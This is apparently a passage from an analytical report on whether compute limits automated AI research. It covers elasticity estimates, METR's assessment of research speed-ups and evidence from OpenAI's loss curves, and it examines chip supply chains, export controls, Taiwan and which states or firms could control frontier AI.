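Two of the shorter estimates can be tested in 2027. The new gallium projects should approach full capacity that year, and if they succeed, the price of gallium outside China should fall toward the Chinese price. TSMC's second Arizona plant is due to begin production in the third quarter. If it starts on time and quickly matches Taiwan's yields, the next plants may take closer to the two years TSMC has promised.

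## Which input limits progress if AI does the AI research?

A country without strong universities might need 15 years to build a research workforce. If AI systems can do researchers' work, the country needs only a good enough model and the chips to run it. A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, each with all the skills of the original, so the supply of research labor would depend mostly on compute.

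Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this in a short formula:

L = H + A·K ÷ c

Total research labor is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available compute can run. Better algorithms increase the second number by reducing the compute each AI researcher needs. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people and enough chips for 9,000 AI researchers, or 10,000 researchers in all. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed per AI researcher, the same chips can run 18,000, for a total of 19,000. The new researchers can look for further improvements, so progress might keep speeding up on the same hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

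But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and the supply of chips doesn't grow just because there are more researchers. People disagree about how much this would slow research.

### What a hundred times the labor would do

The production function from the first section gives a rough answer, with research labor and compute for experiments as the inputs and the speed of algorithmic progress as the output. If the inputs have equal weight, and labor rises from 1 to 100 while compute stays at 1, the speedup depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1), or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, the factor is the square root of 100, or 10. At an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1)², or about 30.

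| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labor | Highest speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 6× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the speed of progress, however many AI researchers a company runs. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times the labor brings progress within about 1 percent of that limit. At 1 or above there is no limit, although progress could still slow down if good ideas became harder to find. People who expect very different futures from automated research may therefore disagree mainly about this number.

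The speed-up also depends on the weight given to labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers technology in general, gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending. At an elasticity of 1, 100 times as much labor would then make progress 25 times as fast. AI companies spend much more on compute than on people, so labor may have a lower weight in their research. At a weight of 0.3, the same increase would make progress only four times as fast.

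### The case that experiments set the limit

Many promising ideas in machine learning fail, and usually nobody can tell which until someone tests them. Good judgment saves compute, but even the best ideas need testing, so beyond some point more thinking would help little. As researchers use up the easy discoveries, each new one takes more experiments. With a fixed number of chips, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

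This objection is stronger because some of the best ideas, like the Transformer, show their full value only in large models, so a million AI researchers with a small cluster might miss the next such idea.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds to Epoch AI's version of the objection, which is based on economic data. Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, progress can never be more than five or six times as fast as it is now without more compute. Epoch AI thought a software explosion would then end before software became ten times as efficient.

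Davidson doubts that factory data are a good guide to AI research. The data cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital roughly doubled, whereas automated research could multiply it by thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but automated researchers could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

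Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models. A skeptic could answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good reply to the claim that progress strictly requires frontier-sized experiments, but it is weaker evidence about a future with fixed hardware, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew rapidly over those years.

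Davidson, the best-known critic of the bottleneck objection, gives a best guess for the elasticity of between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the compute limit hardly matters at first, since a hundred times the labor still speeds up progress six- to tenfold. The limit would begin to matter only with many thousands of times as much labor. Still, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

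### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

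The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which means a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with about 380 times as much compute per employee. If that is right, labor can easily replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not cap progress.

The other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to their company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the data show companies spending a growing share of their research budgets on experiments anyway, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more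 experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this could badly distort the second estimate, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year. Companies also bought more compute mainly because bigger models kept working better, and they would have bought a lot more even if its price hadn't fallen, which would make the baseline estimate of 2.58 too high.

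Whitfill and Wu's checks suggest that their estimates are fragile. The baseline falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a limit on progress. With equal weights, that limit would be about 300 times the current speed.

Later papers have mostly assumed an elasticity instead of estimating one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks and leaves a full account of compute's role in research to others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, estimates how much more productive research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Progress could sustain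 its own acceleration if each point made research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper's rough estimate is 9 percent, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, but it finds the effect has been growing.

### A contest with equal compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and AI the same amount of compute, which is a more direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments. It used eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training text and fine-tuning models. A person or a model designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

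Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, since better judgment substituted for some of the experiments. Another part of the study suggests the same. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed half the gap between a crude guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by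 October 2030.

But judgment doesn't easily replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the earlier Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the margin of error includes no improvement, and it cost 53 percent more to run. The quality of the models' final results has doubled at a steady rate, about every 15 months, so models' speed at matching experts is improving much faster than their ability to surpass them.

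In these tests, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, which is about 35 percent of the total for Opus 5.5 and 1 percent of the total for the human expert. As AI makes labor cheaper, experiments will make up a growing share of a laboratory's costs.

Frontier research is harder than these tests because it uses thousands of chips and researchers often have to work out what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half. That result is uncertain because they tested so few problems.

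Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality and found that none contained a truly new component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so the test can't show whether people or AI are more likely to invent something as important as the Transformer.

Progress may also be limited by the choice of which problems to work on, a skill that is hard to measure because good researchers often disagree. Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers agree with the test's answers 77 percent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but did much worse on specific approaches. A company with plenty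 of AI systems doing research might therefore still depend on a few people to decide what those systems study.

### Is research already speeding up?

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included.

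Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra labor doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in compute. The next table shows how much labor a given speed-up would take, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity | Labor for 2× speed | Labor for 4× speed | Labor for 10× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
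| 0.7 | 5.4× | about 200× | impossible |
| 0.83 | 4.5× | 27× | about 810× |
| 1 | 4× | 16× | 100× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 9× | 28× |

If Anthropic did double its pace, the top row looks wrong, though only just. With a labor weight of 0.7, even an elasticity of 0.5 would allow progress to go 3.3 times as fast. The other rows need similar amounts of labor for a doubling, so a doubling wouldn't show which of them is right. A fourfold speed-up would be much more informative. Davidson accepts this but still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

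AI may also have contributed less than METR thinks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's acceleration, which began in late 2025, could be the same step taken later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

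### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) gave the pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

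Steady growth in compute can't explain this fall in loss. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the fall should have slowed. Either OpenAI suddenly put much more compute into each model, or its methods improved much faster, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. More compute would support the view that chips limit progress, while better methods would show that a company can speed up without waiting for chips.

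It also doesn't show that AI made the discoveries. The LessWrong commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used compute it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described the model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, much of the acceleration came from catching up, and it should fade.

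The low starting point gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact, but doubts it.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broad capability measures haven't accelerated along with OpenAI's improvements in loss. As a possible explanation, METR suggested in December that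 models may differ in how well they use longer answers. The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved very quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about why.

Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If companies also published the compute used for each model and for experiments, outsiders could see how much of the improvement came from better methods. If compute growth slowed and algorithms kept improving just as fast, chips would look much less like the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists power, capital and broader economic growth as things that might slow compute growth.

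### Who gains from automated research

The elasticity of substitution matters a great deal for how fast AI improves, but less for who leads. The target of an embargo on one input normally keeps its other inputs, which limits the damage if they are good substitutes. The target loses that protection if AI does nearly all the research, because its experiments and its researchers both run on chips. A 90 percent cut in compute then reduces both by 90 percent, so research input falls to 10 percent of normal whatever the elasticity.

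If AI does the research, a shortage of chips could cause a long delay. Suppose two countries start with the same algorithms, leave all research to AI and learn nothing from each other. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model with fixed hardware, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute, roughly China's position relative to the United States, would take seven years to make the progress its rival makes in one. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which reduces the advantage of having more of them. If doubling research effort raised the rate of discovery by only 41 percent, the country with less compute would take about 2.6 years.

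Both figures are far longer than the seven- to nine-month lag calculated for the same compute gap in the section on chip controls. That calculation assumed that both sides had equally good methods. When AI does the research, the holder of the most compute has more reason to keep its discoveries secret, and everyone else has more reason to steal them. Anthropic already seems to share this view. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

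The holder of the best model gains as well. If experimental efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a laboratory whose models are three months behind gets half as much out of each chip it uses for experiments, and one six months behind gets a quarter. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips and a three-month lag would have the equivalent of a fourteenth of its rival's experimental compute. This calculation extrapolates a trend on eight small problems to frontier research, so it may well overstate the disadvantage of the laboratory that is behind. Still, it shows why a company might use its best model in its own research for several months before selling it.

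A stolen model would also be worth more than it is today, because the thief could use it to do AI research as well as offer it as a product. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model and their experiments.

A country with few researchers, such as the United Arab Emirates, could download an open-weight model and have a large research workforce as soon as it had the chips, without first training a generation of scientists. But it would then depend on American export licenses instead of foreign researchers. China would lose part of its advantage. Its universities train about half the researchers who publish at the leading AI conference, which matters less if anyone with chips can run AI researchers. China's supply of people would still help with the work AI does badly, including choosing problems and building chip factories.

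If experiments limit progress, electricity becomes more valuable along with chips, because whoever can install and power the most new chips wins. A software explosion on existing hardware would need no new power plants, so a shortage of electricity couldn't stop it.

### What research inside a data center can't speed up

AI researchers can improve a model's mathematics without leaving the data center, since a program can check the answers. But somebody has to run a trial to learn how a new drug affects patients, or make wafers to learn how a new chemical affects defects in a chip factory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimizing AI code, from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could improve very fast while broad ones improve slowly. Data from experiments would then become more valuable, and so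 would the companies and laboratories that produce it.

People may be an even slower part of the process. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

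Their argument is strongest outside AI companies. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can reorganize around AI, while an AI laboratory has fewer rules to follow and employees who build the tools themselves. But people can slow the work even in a laboratory. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn find a similar effect when they put their results into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. With AI doing all the research, progress keeps accelerating on its own under most of the paper's assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress never keeps accelerating on its own once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

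Slow adoption would also reduce the value of a short lead. A country whose AI is six months ahead gains little if its army and factories take ten years to use it, because its rival will have the same AI long before then. Chokepoints that last only a year or two would therefore matter less relative to the machines that take a decade to copy.

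## Could one state or one firm hold a chokepoint alone?

ASML makes machines that China may need a decade or more to copy, and it can charge a high price for them, but the Dutch government decides whether ASML may sell them to China. Neither can tell TSMC which chips to make with the machines. People who say that someone "controls" frontier AI may mean the power to charge a high price for an input, to block its sale, or to decide how it is used, and few actors fully hold more than one of these powers.

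The power to stop others is the ability to withhold an input they need. The power to charge is the ability to get much more for the input than it costs to supply. The power to command is the ability to decide what others do with the input, such as which models they train and who may use those models. A company gives up nearly all control over a chip when it sells it, but if it rents the chip out, it can attach conditions and end the lease.

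| Actor | Stop others | Charge them | Command what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Yes for advanced chips, only with allies for older chipmaking machines | A little, through tariffs and license conditions | Partly, over companies on its soil |
| Dutch government | Yes for EUV machines | Hardly | No |
| ASML | Only if it gives up sales | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Partly, since customers have other chips | Yes | No |
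| Cloud companies | Partly, since there are several | Yes | A little, through contracts |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Only from their own models | Yes, their users | Only over use of their own models |

### Allies with vetoes

The United States comes closest to being able to stop others alone, because its foreign direct product rule lets it block a delivery from TSMC to a Chinese company. But it can't make frontier chips alone. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, and that many of the advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. They conclude that democracies can lead in AI only as a coalition.

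Making a chip requires every step in the process, so a country with a monopoly on one step can stop everyone else from making chips. The Netherlands, for example, can keep EUV machines out of China on its own. But if two countries sell substitutes, both have to block sales. Nikon, a Japanese company, also makes immersion DUV machines, so a Dutch ban on exporting them would achieve less if Japan let Nikon keep selling.

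Getting every supplier country to refuse sales takes time. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but Japan's rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese factories could keep buying from both countries in the meantime.

The MATCH Act would replace this kind of persuasion with a 150-day deadline. If the Netherlands and Japan missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Members of Congress are trying to attach the act to the annual defense bill and pass it before the holiday recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, "US Congress pushes MATCH Act to widen chip equipment ban, with ASML first in line").

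Responding to a US bill to curb ASML's sales, the Dutch trade minister said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30 (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicizing the quarrel, but its story came from Politico. The Dutch parliament also sent American lawmakers a letter of protest (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters).

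The bill would cost ASML money, but the company could survive it. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's expected sales this year, and JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions would reduce its 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Demand for AI chips has brought ASML record sales. The Netherlands' objection to another country setting Dutch export policy may therefore matter as much as the lost revenue.

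The United States and the Netherlands could each do the other serious harm. ASML builds its EUV light source in San Diego, so Washington could in principle stop production of the machines. But then Intel's and TSMC's factories in Arizona would get no new machines either, which makes the threat hard to believe and gives the Dutch room to bargain. If Congress passes the bill and the Netherlands complies, the United States will have overruled an ally on machines the ally builds. An exemption for ASML would show that the Dutch have a real veto.

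China can also refuse to buy. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get its approval before buying them. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested Nvidia hadn't sold any by the spring of 2026. Washington can't use a chip as leverage over a country that doesn't want it, although Beijing's refusal has some of the same effect as an embargo.

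Countries that host data centers have a weaker hold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare them to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if it could credibly take that compute offline. But an oil exporter that cuts production can sell the oil later, while idle chips lose value every month. A host that switched off American companies' chips would also struggle to get new ones.

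### What an attack on Taiwan could take

China could stop most of the world's advanced chip production by attacking Taiwan, without any ally's consent. A 2022 industry report forecast that American output would fall 11 percent if Taiwan stopped supplying chips, according to TechSpot. Companies that design their own chips still face this risk. TSMC makes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

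Capturing a working industry would be much harder. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, chemicals and software in Europe, Japan and the United States (Taipei Times, 2022). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States wouldn't have to bomb the factories to keep China from using them, because it could bar American companies from maintaining the machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau has made a similar argument.

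This seems right for the most advanced chips, though nobody knows how long the factories could run on stocks and improvised repairs. Chinese engineers have years of experience with DUV machines and might keep some older production lines going. But they have no factory experience with EUV machines, and many of TSMC's own engineers might flee or refuse to help.

China might not want TSMC's factories. Its regulators are considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, which suggests that China already plans to manage without it. One analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware speculates that China could be aiming to destroy TSMC.

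Destroying TSMC would do more to freeze the American lead than to reverse it. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States had 72 percent of them and China 10 percent, the gap was about 12 million. Huawei plans to produce about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate China would need 25 years to close the gap, or nearly five if output doubled every year. This assumes that existing chips keep working and that American companies get no new ones from anywhere else.

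A forced sale might be a greater danger than an invasion. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military pressure cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers backed by Chinese state credit then offer about $153 billion for 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's sea and air traffic if the deal goes through. The engineers and machines would stay in place. Washington could still cut off parts and service, but that would shut down factories its own AI companies depend on. The scenario's weak point is that Taiwan's government would have to agree to the sale.

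The US government is trying to reduce the danger of relying on Taiwan for chips through tariffs, equity stakes and demands on executives. In January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. That looks very unlikely for the most advanced chips, because even if TSMC builds every plant it has announced in Arizona, those plants would have only about 30 percent of its leading-edge capacity. As more production moves, Taiwan can also rely less on other countries defending it for the sake of its chips.

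### Why chip suppliers earn so much and command so little

ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 43 percent. Nvidia and TSMC are also extremely profitable, but none of the three can decide which company or country leads in AI.

Governments decide where these companies may sell. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales will only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster, but ASML still has to obey. Nvidia also had to obey when Washington stopped sales of the H20.

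The suppliers also need one another. Nvidia has no chip factories and relies on TSMC, which can't make leading-edge chips without ASML's machines. ASML in turn needs customers who can afford those machines. If ASML tried to control AI by refusing to supply TSMC, it would lose one of its biggest buyers and provoke several governments.

Nvidia's customers have alternatives, such as the chips that Google and Amazon design. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 chips with the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s at one Indiana campus, possibly half of all its compute. Such chips limit what Nvidia can charge but do little to weaken TSMC, which makes most of the rival chips as well as Nvidia's.

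Competition law keeps a dominant supplier from extending its control. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later. But American law generally doesn't stop a monopolist from charging high prices, so competition law limits this power less than the other restraints do.

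Nvidia has the most influence during a shortage. If it charges less than buyers would pay, it has more orders than chips and must choose whom to supply first. A start-up supplied first can get months ahead of one supplied last. But this influence disappears when supply catches up with demand, and the largest customers can respond by ordering more chips from Google or designing their own.

### When each supplier has a monopoly

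In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out what happens when separate monopolists sell inputs that buyers need together. His example was copper and zinc, which make brass. Suppose the two metals cost nothing to produce, and buyers want 1 − p units of brass when the metals together cost p.

If one company owns both inputs and charges a price p, it earns p(1 − p). It earns the most at a price of 1/2, where it sells half a unit and earns 1/4.

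Now suppose two companies each own one input and charge a and b. The first earns a(1 − a − b), which is highest when a = (1 − b)/2. By the same reasoning, the second charges b = (1 − a)/2. Both equations hold only when each charges 1/3. The total price rises to 2/3, sales fall to 1/3, and the companies earn 1/9 each, or 2/9 together.

| Separate monopolists | Price each charges | Total price | Amount sold | Combined profit |
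|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |

When separate monopolists each control an essential input, buyers pay more and the owners earn less than if one company owned them all, because each owner ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its price. If Nvidia, TSMC and ASML were three such monopolists, with linear demand and no production costs, a merger would lower the total price from 3/4 to 1/2 of the price at which demand falls to zero, and output would double. But whoever ran the merged company could cut off any AI developer in the world. Splitting the chain among several companies protects developers from that, though not from high prices.

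Real suppliers can avoid part of this problem by signing long contracts that fix quantities as well as prices. Nvidia also has competitors, which the model leaves out, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The same effect applies to governments. If the US and Dutch governments each attach conditions to the same sale, the buyer has to satisfy both and may decide to build its own supply.

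### How much compute developers have

An AI developer doesn't need to own the chip supply chain if it can get most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic at least 1 million. Together they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute. Adding xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta probably brings the total to less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, video generation, recommendation systems and other uses.

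The two leaders' share of the world's compute could grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80 percent in five years.

The illustration assumes that both growth rates stay constant, although neither has a long record. If the two companies grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have 43 percent after five years instead of 80. If they grew no faster than the rest of the world, they would stay at 20 percent. Even the 80 percent would be split between two fierce rivals, so neither would necessarily have a majority.

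It also assumes that the world's compute can keep tripling every year, which would make it 243 times as large in five years. Epoch AI doubts that the leaders could keep quadrupling their own compute once they used most of the world's supply. Total investment would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8 percent of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

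### Landlords and lenders

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, often from competitors. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google's models compete with Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. xAI could have used that compute to train a rival model, but presumably the rent was worth more to it.

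Companies that rent out compute can charge a lot while it is scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output at a given price is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing 3.4-fold. If both trends held, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year. These estimates are very uncertain, but the price of renting a chip had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

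A cloud company could do more harm by refusing to renew its contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic could move some of its work to another provider. It would lose most of its compute only if Amazon and Google both refused. They have little reason to, since both own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute.

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can afford them only if it keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it. Some of its landlords are exposed too, because they are building data centers that need a tenant of Anthropic's size.

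Capital is arguably a sixth input, since a company without it can't get the other five. It partly explains who has compute today. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but those companies also spend less than American ones, and Europe has little compute even though it faces no embargo. Capital also has many sources, so no single investor or government could cut a promising developer off from all of them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the value of Europe's public companies at about $18 trillion and note that Norway's government fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

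Frontier AI now needs so much capital, though, that few sources can supply it. Investment in data centers already consumes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If only five or six companies could finance a frontier developer, and all of them also rented out chips, they could demand a say in how it ran its business. A fall in share prices would probably hurt nearly every developer at once, making capital a bottleneck that nobody controlled.

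Money can't overcome every other shortage. China has spent heavily on its chip industry and still can't buy an EUV machine. Among the companies that governments allow to buy chips, capital determines which ones get the most.

### What a government can do to companies on its soil

A government has far more power over a domestic developer than over a foreign one. Once a company has put billions of dollars' worth of chips in a data center, it can't easily leave. Officials can inspect the site, tax it or refuse it permits. In the United Arab Emirates, they can also direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority.

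American officials have a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the federal government put some customers ahead of others for goods in short supply. In an emergency, it might use the law to send chips or electrical transformers to one favored project. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that such orders could easily go wrong in a fast-moving industry, and that officials should mostly try to increase supply instead.

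But the president can't simply take over a company. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he lacked the authority. A president who wanted to take over American data centers would probably need Congress to pass a new law, which it might do quickly if it feared losing a war.

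Staff are another limit. The government could give orders to a laboratory, but researchers could quit, and those who stayed might work badly. This limit would weaken if AI systems did most of the research, because a few loyal employees could then run those systems.

China has fewer legal obstacles. It already decides whether companies may buy Nvidia's chips and restricts travel by some top researchers. According to Graylin, it has also pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. But Graylin describes the industry as fiercely competitive, not as an arm of the state. Beijing could probably merge its laboratories' compute into one project faster than Washington could, but it would have only about a seventh as much compute.

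### What one actor would need

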